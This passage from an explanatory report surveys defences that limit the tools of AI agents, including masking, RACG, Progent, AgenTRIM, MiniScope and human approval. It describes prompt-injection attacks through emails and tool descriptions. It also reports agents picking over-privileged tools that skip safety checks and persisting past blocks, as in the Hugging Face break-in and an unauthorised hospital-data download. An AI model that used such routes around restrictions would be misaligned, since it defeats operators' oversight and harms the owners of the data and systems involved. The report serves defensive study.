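The attacker can still influence the summary, for example by getting the model to leave out a warning from the bank. Other tools may also leak data. An agent that can open web pages can put the text of an email into the address it requests, and the website's owner can read it. The developer therefore has to withhold every tool that can send data out, including those built for other purposes.

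*Parallax* (2026) describes an agent that starts with a single tool, which loads groups of other tools when a task requires them. If the agent summarises a text without loading any group, an attacker has nothing to exploit. That works for text the user pastes in, but an agent summarising an inbox needs at least a tool for reading it. The agent also chooses which groups to load, so an injected instruction could tell it to load the email tools first, and Parallax still needs the separate validation step that follows.

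### Action masking

The simplest algorithm for withholding an action comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. At each step, the program gives every action i a score, zᵢ. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Action masking sets the score of a disallowed action to minus infinity before applying this formula. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the action's probability is exactly zero. The table shows three actions with invented scores.

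| Action | Score | Probability | Score after masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2 | 24.5% | 2 | 73.1% |
| Archive | 1 | 9.0% | 1 | 26.9% |
| Delete | 3 | 66.5% | −∞ | 0% |

The mask reduces the program's chance of deleting the message from about two-thirds to zero, no matter how high the original score was. Reading remains 2.7 times as likely as archiving, because the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the permitted actions. If the mask disallows every action, the formula divides by zero, so the designer has to leave at least one harmless action available, such as stopping.

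Language models write one piece of a word at a time, choosing each with the same formula. Software that controls the model's output can therefore block any piece that would not continue the name of a permitted tool or would break the required format for the tool's arguments.

Masking is mathematically guaranteed to block an action only if somebody has listed the action and classified it correctly. Masking "delete" does not stop an agent from deleting messages if it can use a command line or move them to a bin that empties automatically after 30 days. Masking also applies to each action separately, so it can allow harmful combinations. For example, an agent that is permitted to read a private file and post a public comment can publish the file.

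### Capability minimisation

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which tools to mask, called Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). It shows an agent a tool only when the task needs it next and, if the tool is risky, only after a trusted source has authorised it.

A designer first writes a contract for every tool. It states which facts must hold before the tool can run, which facts the tool adds, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. At each step, RACG compares the facts so far with the goal:

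1. It searches for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the present facts to the goal.
2. It selects the tools in that chain that could run now.
3. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool that lacks authorisation.
4. If nothing is left, it offers the least risky tool that could obtain the authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm a payment. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

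For the request "Summarize Dana's budget email", the chain is search, read and summarize, so the send tool never appears. If the user asks for a reply, the chain is search, read, draft and send, and the send tool stays hidden until the facts include a confirmed recipient.

Risk affects both the removal of unauthorised tools and the choice of chain. In the experiments, a chain's score was

number of steps + λ × total risk,

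where a low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The designer chooses λ. Suppose one chain has a single high-risk step and another has three low-risk steps. With λ = 0.25, the risky chain scores 2 and the safe one 3, so RACG prefers the risky one. With λ = 2, the risky chain scores 9 and the safe one wins.

Iyer and Suresh Babu classify tools by risk. Tools that only read are low-risk. Tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, are medium-risk. Tools whose actions are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer money are high-risk. Two people classified the tools independently and disagreed about some, such as a calendar update that could move a legal deadline. Iyer and Suresh Babu write that they always took the higher rating in such cases, but calendar updates are still medium-risk in their list.

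The RiskGate benchmark has 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files, and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. For the attacks, each of these 80 tasks contained an injected instruction, worded in three ways, which gave 240 trials per method. The main test replaced the language model with a simple script that followed every injected instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible, so it represents the worst case.

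| Tools the script could see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those next in the chain, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| RACG with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
| RACG with λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

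The zero results mostly from the design, since the script could not call a tool it did not have. The 25 per cent also reflects how Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, because 20 of the 80 contained a dangerous shortcut that a filter would leave available if it ignored risk.

They then repeated the attacks with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Every model called the targeted tool in exactly 25 per cent of trials when the filter ignored risk, and in none with RACG. Such different models are unlikely to be equally susceptible to the attacks, so the rates probably matched because the filter showed the models very few tools and the software forced them to pick one where the service allowed it. The test confirms that models cannot call a hidden tool, but it gives little evidence of how often they obey attackers.

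With λ = 2, withholding tools caused no failed tasks, but the models used about 17 per cent more text per task. With λ = 0.5, RACG selected the risky shortcut, then withheld the tool because nobody had authorised it, and the script could not continue. The failures, 11 per cent of all tasks, correspond to the 20 tasks with shortcuts, which were half of those that needed an authorised action. A badly chosen λ can therefore cause many wrongful blocks. These may be more common with real tools, because their contracts can be wrong, whereas the benchmark's designers knew a working route for every task.

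The method also depends on where the authorisation comes from. When attackers could write the authorising facts through injected text, attacks again succeeded in 25 per cent of trials. In RiskGate, reading an email can establish that its deletion is "approved". Iyer and Suresh Babu require such facts to come from verified metadata or an explicit user action, not from the email's text. But metadata can show at most who sent a message, not whether the user wants to delete it. RACG also doesn't check a tool's arguments, so once the send tool is available, an attacker may still be able to change the recipient.

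### Tool filters, call checks and account permissions

RACG requires a known goal and a known chain of tools that reaches it, but many requests don't reveal these. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the user's request gives no sign that the agent will need Slack.

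A simple tool filter uses a language model to select tools based on the original request before the agent starts, and withholds the rest. *Evolution Under Fire* notes that this stops attacks that need an unrelated tool but can also stop legitimate work that needs an unforeseen one. If the system instead added a tool whenever an email called for it, an attacker's email could add tools too.

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, checks the tool name and arguments in each call against a list of rules. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, tests whether the new rules permit anything that the old ones did not. If the new rules only narrow the permissions, they take effect automatically. For instance, once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the rules can limit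 Slack messages to that name. New rules that permit more need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, Progent approved all new permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user.

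On AgentDojo, the simple tool filter let more attacks through than Progent did, and the agent completed fewer tasks, because the filter ignores the arguments of a tool call. For example, it must either allow email to everybody or block email altogether. Some models are less vulnerable to begin with. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence, and 0.5 per cent succeeded with Progent.

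*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which a language model sets the permitted tools and argument limits from the user's objective and never loosens them. Nothing the agent reads can influence these rules, so an attacker's email cannot add a tool. But the model has to anticipate what Alice's list might contain.

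*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first checks an agent for unlisted actions. Before the agent goes into service, the software searches its code for tools and runs the agent to confirm that each one works. In tests on 500 agent configurations, the software missed 0.3 per cent of the tools and reported none that did not exist. It then labels tools that change something outside the agent as high-risk and the rest as low-risk.

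While an agent works, AgenTRIM chooses which tools to show it based on the calls it proposes. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, AgenTRIM shows it all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, AgenTRIM shows it just the tools for those calls. If it proposes both kinds, AgenTRIM delays the high-risk calls. A hijacked agent that proposes only to send money would still get the tool for sending money. Stopping the attack then depends on a second language model, which approves or rejects each high-risk call. That model sees only a summary of the task's progress, but the summary is based partly on tool outputs, which an attacker may have written.

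*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) restricts the agent's access to the user's accounts instead. Services such as Gmail and Dropbox already divide access into scopes, each covering a group of actions. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the agent's plan and asks the user to grant it. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and forwards the agent's calls only if the granted scopes allow them.

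Scopes are coarse, so if an agent legitimately needs to send email, MiniScope does not directly prevent it from sending a second message to an attacker under the same scope. A task may also have more than one smallest set of sufficient permissions, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), because two permissions can each be sufficient without either including the other. For example, one might cover every message in a single folder and another the subject lines of all messages. Which is safer depends on what the messages contain.

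| System | Where it acts | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACG | Tool list | 25% with a filter that ignores risk, 0% with RACG (its own benchmark) | None failed at the recommended setting |
| AgenTRIM | Tool list, then approval of high-risk calls | Fewer than with any of the benchmark's own defences (AgentDojo) | More completed than without it |
| Progent | Name and arguments of each call | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it (AgentDojo) | About as many completed as without it |
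| MiniScope | Permissions on the user's accounts | Not among its measures | 1 to 7% slower, with requests for permission |

The systems can't be ranked from these results, because the benchmarks and models differ. The results do suggest that software can withhold tools without causing many tasks to fail, if it chooses the tools well. However, the developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) often had to reduce risk by limiting autonomy, tool use and open-ended goals, the features that made their products agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that researchers also measure wrongful blocks and the burden on users, since a system can have a low rate of successful attacks and still do badly on both.

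### Blacklists of screen elements

An agent that operates a graphical interface has no tool list to shorten, and Progent cannot yet handle such interfaces. *InfraMind* blacklists certain on-screen controls in the software that manages data centres. An object detector first finds the buttons, boxes and icons in a screenshot. CLIP, a model that represents images as numbers so that similar images get similar numbers, then compares each of these elements with pictures of prohibited ones.

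The blacklist applies while the agent learns the software by clicking on everything it finds. The agent does this in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can restore to an earlier state after each click. Restoring the machine undoes changes to the software but can't undo a shutdown command that has already reached real equipment, so some buttons must stay off limits even in the virtual machine.

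During real work, the agent may need to click a dangerous button, such as one that deletes a server. InfraMind compares the button with a second collection of pictures and, if it finds a match, prompts the operator to approve or reject the click. In a case study, InfraMind prompted the operator before deleting a server, whereas another agent, UI-TARS, deleted it without prompting.

One case is too few to estimate how many dangerous buttons the system would miss. InfraMind completed 83.3 per cent of its attempts at tasks on one data-centre platform and 76.7 per cent on another. The researchers did not test it without the blacklist, so we don't know how many of the failures the blacklist caused.

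Recognising a button by its appearance is also unreliable. *InfraMind* notes that industrial software often uses generic icons that do not reveal their function. A bin icon might delete a server on one screen and clear a search on another. The detector can also miss elements, and CLIP never compares those with the blacklist. It would be safer to give the agent an account without permission to delete servers, so that the underlying system refuses the command whatever the button looks like.

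### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

A developer who cannot withhold a powerful tool can at least label it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that agents often choose more powerful tools than they need, and that 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30 per cent of test scenarios. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels make such choices less common.

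Eight models were tested on the same 544 scenarios. Each scenario included three standard tools and three riskier ones, and any of the six could do the job. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. A standard tool did this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and records, while a riskier one wrote directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

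Each model worked through the scenarios with no help, with labels on the tools, with an instruction to use the least powerful tool, and with both the labels and the instruction. Each label gave the tool's class and a cost out of ten, such as "administer, cost 8/10". In a fifth condition, each label gave only the tool's response time, to test whether adding text would have an effect regardless of what it said.

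The labels made models less likely to use a risky tool before trying all the standard ones. The rate fell from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B, and from 18.6 to 5.7 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.2. Labels about response time did not reduce this early use for any model. But agents often turned to a risky tool later, and the share of scenarios in which DeepSeek used one at any point rose from 62.9 to 71.3 per cent. The next table shows how often each model finished the task without a risky tool.

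| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
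| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone changed this share by less than three percentage points for six of the eight models. The instruction worked better, perhaps because it told agents to retry at the same level of privilege. Adding labels to the instruction helped five models but not GPT-5.2, Claude or Llama. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but Claude's drop from 30 to 20 per cent is hard to attribute to chance.

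Labels usually caused few additional task failures. The share of tasks completed by any means fell by 5.1 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 4.8 for GPT-5.2, rose by 10.3 for DeepSeek, and changed by less than three for four other models. It fell by 36.8 points for Llama, which often responded to an error by calling tools that did not exist. Claude's low scores have a more harmless cause, as it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure.

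Removing the risky tools would have prevented agents from using them, and agents could still have finished every task by retrying a standard tool. The experiment didn't test whether they would have retried or given up. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels alongside enforcement, to guide an agent's choice among the tools it is allowed to use.

The labels also have to come from a trustworthy source. In a smaller test on the two Qwen3 models, most of the effect remained when 30 per cent of the costs were random, so labels need not be perfect. But a model may also follow a false label, and an attacker who can edit a tool's description could make a dangerous tool look harmless.

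### Asking a person to approve each action

Developers can also leave a tool available but require a person to approve its use. The agent can't use the tool without that approval, but the protection depends on how carefully the person reviews each request.

Zhu and colleagues describe how AI products asked users for permission in late 2025. When users connected their own tools to Claude, it showed them every call and its arguments for approval. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asked only about high-risk actions such as using the network. The standard connections from ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail asked once, at the start. Approving every call lets users catch strange requests, but Zhu and colleagues warn that it often leads to decision fatigue, much as clinicians tire of alerts. Approving once avoids this fatigue but gives users little control afterwards.

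MiniScope stores the permissions a user has granted so that it can ask less often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it needed confirmation at a rate of 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the type of user. These figures measure how often the system would interrupt people, but because simulated users don't get tired, the simulation can't show how carefully people would read the requests.

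Progent requires a person's approval only when a change to its rules would permit something new, which was true of 6 per cent of rule changes on AgentDojo. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls a day, each call is followed by a possible rule change, and a person needs 15 seconds to read a request. Approving every call would take 50 minutes a day, while approving 6 per cent of the changes would take three minutes. The person would also have more reason to pay attention, because each request would be unusual.

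When a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. When everything was approved automatically, only 1% succeeded, since the rules already blocked nearly all attacks. Someone reviewing rules for a security experiment is also likely to be more careful than a user with other work to do.

A task that needs a person's approval can fail if the person refuses a legitimate request or isn't there to answer it, as may happen when an agent works overnight. Shi and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but their agents completed more tasks when the rules could expand than when the initial rules stayed fixed. Refusing every expansion would therefore probably block some legitimate work.

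Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues think that even a person could not easily identify these attacks without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

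## What AI agents do when the permitted route fails

An agent can use more power than its task needs even when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) call this over-privileged tool selection, which means calling a powerful tool before trying a weaker one that would do the job. Suppose a college asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent is permitted to use either the adviser's enrolment form or an administrator's tool that enrols anybody without the usual checks. If it uses the administrator's tool and has the wrong student, there are no checks left to catch the error.

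### Tasks that a weaker tool can complete

Yang and colleagues had a language model write the 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues later used to test labels. The scenarios cover eight fields, including healthcare, government and databases, and each offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Two language models had to agree that every tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a more powerful one. Human reviewers then discarded unclear cases.

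The agent has five turns. Each standard tool fails once and then works, while the powerful tools work immediately. The table shows how often each model called a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones, both overall and for two of the five types of risk in the scenarios. The overall rates for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM-5 come from adding up the results by type of risk.

| Model | All scenarios | Powerful tool skips a safety check | Powerful tool affects more people or systems |
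|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
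| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Most models were much more likely to skip a check than to change more than the user asked for. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping a check gives agents more flexibility, so they are more likely to do it when they are uncertain or a tool has failed, whereas making a wider change means deliberately affecting more people or systems.

The rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. When Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test, Llama's rate was 12.9 per cent instead of 55.9, and DeepSeek's was 18.6 instead of 31.8. Adding response times to the tool descriptions, which are unrelated to privilege, raised DeepSeek's rate to 30.7 per cent. The standard instructions in both studies also allowed agents to try other tools after a failure, which may have encouraged some of the choices that count against them in the benchmark.

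### After a temporary failure

GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool too early in 53 scenarios. It did so immediately in 5 of them, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This suggests that failures make agents more likely to choose powerful tools, but every scenario in the original study included failures, so it had no failure-free scenarios for comparison.

Parkinson and colleagues tested three small models both when every tool worked the first time and when the standard tools failed at first. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1 per cent of scenarios when every tool worked and in 56.6 per cent when the standard tools failed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1 and 63.4 per cent. Llama's rate was the same in both conditions. The two Qwen models therefore chose over-privileged tools mostly in reaction to an error message, even though repeating the same call would have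 worked.

The benchmark's main measure also misses many of these reactions because it excludes any use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried all three standard tools, even though each would work on a second call. In the repeat, Kimi used a powerful tool before trying all three standard tools in only 18.0 per cent of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3 per cent.

### Instructions and training

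Both studies tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. Yang and colleagues found that it helped, but less as failures accumulated. In the repeat, the instruction often delayed the use of powerful tools instead of preventing it. Kimi's early use fell from 18.0 to 3.9 per cent of scenarios, but it still eventually used a powerful tool in 69.1 per cent. Qwen3-8B's early use fell by almost half, while its use at any point stayed at about 70 per cent.

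Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues applied one such method, AgentAlign, to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour on a separate test fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged selection rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Ministral-8B's rate of over-privileged selection fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent. This is not very surprising, since enrolling a student is a harmless request that the model has no reason to refuse.

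They then trained models specifically to prefer weaker tools. The models first imitated about 2,000 worked examples, then practised on new scenarios and received a reward for each attempt:

- 1 for completing the task with standard tools only
- 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying every standard one
- −1 for using a powerful tool earlier
- 0.1 for most other outcomes, such as trying one standard tool and stopping

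A small adjustment discouraged long answers. Over-privileged selection by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and the three trained models kept at least 95.8 per cent of their scores on general tests. This is the largest improvement in the study, but in both training and the test, every standard tool failed once and then worked. The models may partly have learned that a second try succeeds, which would help little when a tool stays broken. Eventually using a powerful tool also earns more reward than stopping early to report a problem.

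### Why agents substitute

Developers train agents to complete tasks, so when one action fails, an agent may try any other available action that would achieve the goal. Blocking one action therefore stops the agent only if no others would work. The goal itself is no reason to prefer a weak tool over a powerful one, so that preference has to come from training, an instruction or a label.

The text that models write while working fits this explanation. In one scenario, Qwen3-4B had to correct an article's publication time while the normal tool was temporarily unavailable. The model wrote that "maybe the admin override or superuser patch could work" and used the override. Such text may not reveal what caused the choice, and Yang and colleagues leave the mechanism to further research.

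Training can also directly reward an agent for taking a forbidden route if the grader checks only the result. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks this may have happened with OpenAI's agents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

An agent that works around a blocked route is like a nurse who bypasses an infusion pump's drug library because it lacks the right drug. Both have a legitimate task and take another route when the intended one is closed. But the nurse could lose their licence and may have to explain the decision to a colleague. An agent has no professional liability, so any reluctance to work around the block has to come from its training and instructions.

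An agent can also try far more often. If each attempt has a small, independent chance r of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose r, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand. The chance of at least one success is then 0.3 per cent over three attempts and 63 per cent over a thousand. A restriction that is good enough for a busy nurse, who might try a few times, may therefore be too weak for an agent that can keep trying all night.

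OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical constraint, whereas a model built for long tasks often kept trying. The benchmark's five turns are too few to measure this persistence, so the low rates for some models are weak evidence about agents that run for hours or days.

### Three kinds of restriction

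A developer who does not want an agent to delete customer records can forbid it in the instructions, remove the delete tool from the agent's toolset, or give the agent a database account that cannot delete anything.

An instruction leaves the action available, so it works only if the model follows it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. In one case it disclosed in July 2026, a model told to post its results only to Slack published them on GitHub. The technical barrier behind the instruction also failed.

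Removing a tool from an AI agent's list prevents an action only if the agent can't do the same thing through a general tool or shared service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents without direct internet access reached the internet through a shared internal service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

Refusal by the underlying system is the strongest of the three because it applies whichever tool the agent uses. It can still fail if the check has a flaw or does not cover every route. Financiarul reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model met a block but kept trying until it had downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without authorisation.

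These cases show that each kind of restriction can fail, but not how often. Companies choose what to publish, and they can be slow to do so. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months later. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells AI security, counted 59 public incidents. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. In some cases there was no working restriction to get round. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

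### Enforcement outside the model

An agent may try whatever remains available, so the most important restrictions should not depend on its cooperation. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes an operating-system check for programming agents. Every tool, whether a command line or something narrower, needs the check's approval to read or write a file, use the network or manage another program. However, a language model decides some of these requests, and it can be wrong.

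*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured what agents did after an outside check refused a call. It tested five models and compared bare refusals with ones that explained the reason. With bare refusals, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. With explanations, this fell to 1.4. Across all five models, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719.

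Explanations also helped agents continue legitimately, for example by asking the user for a missing confirmation and then repeating the call. The share of refused actions that ended this way rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. Overall task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Explaining a refusal takes little effort and reduces pointless repetition. Most refused actions still went no further, though stopping was presumably right for some of them.

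Enforcement can also block actions that the agent is authorised to take. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two outside guards on 1,242 harmless conversations each. Tool-Guard blocked calls in 2.6 per cent of conversations, and all of those calls were unauthorised. Policy-Guard blocked calls in 24.7 per cent. It stopped 52 unauthorised calls, but it also delayed 175 authorised ones until the agent completed a step such as getting confirmation, and never approved another 147. Failures rose from 91 with no guard to 174 with Policy-Guard. The 147 authorised calls that were never approved occurred in 101 conversations, 100 of which failed, which is more than enough to account for the increase.

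Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (November 2026) reported that several American banks were restricting their agents' access, credentials and running time. A limit on running time reduces n in the formula above because agents have less time to keep trying. The report relies on unnamed sources and gives no evidence of how well the limits work.

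### Narrow tools and a way to report failure

Giving an agent a narrow tool limits what it can misuse. If the agent only has to change one employee's manager, the developer can supply a tool for that and withhold the one that rewrites the whole staff directory. Tests of tool filtering have measured how withholding tools affects attacks and task completion. Yang and colleagues, like Parkinson and colleagues, left the powerful tools available throughout, so they did not measure what agents do after a temporary failure when they have no powerful tool to use instead.

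If the narrow tool cannot do the job, the agent needs an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible.

A developer could give an agent a tool for reporting that it cannot complete a task, what it tried, and which permission it lacks. Training and evaluation would then have to give credit for accurate reports. Parkinson and colleagues' completion measure gives no such credit, even though Claude often reported that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools.

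The evidence that such a reporting tool would work is only indirect. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that the wording of a search tool's refusal affects whether an agent declines to answer. None of the experiments described here gave agents a separate tool for reporting failure and measured whether they then made fewer substitutions.

Agents might also use such a tool too readily. Claude's completion rate rose from 19.9 to 32.0 per cent when Parkinson and colleagues added the instruction to retry, so some of its earlier reports were premature. A sensible rule would be for agents to retry after a temporary error but report a refusal they have no authorised way to resolve. If a person answers the report quickly, a wrongful block delays the task instead of ending it, which lowers B in the decision rule.
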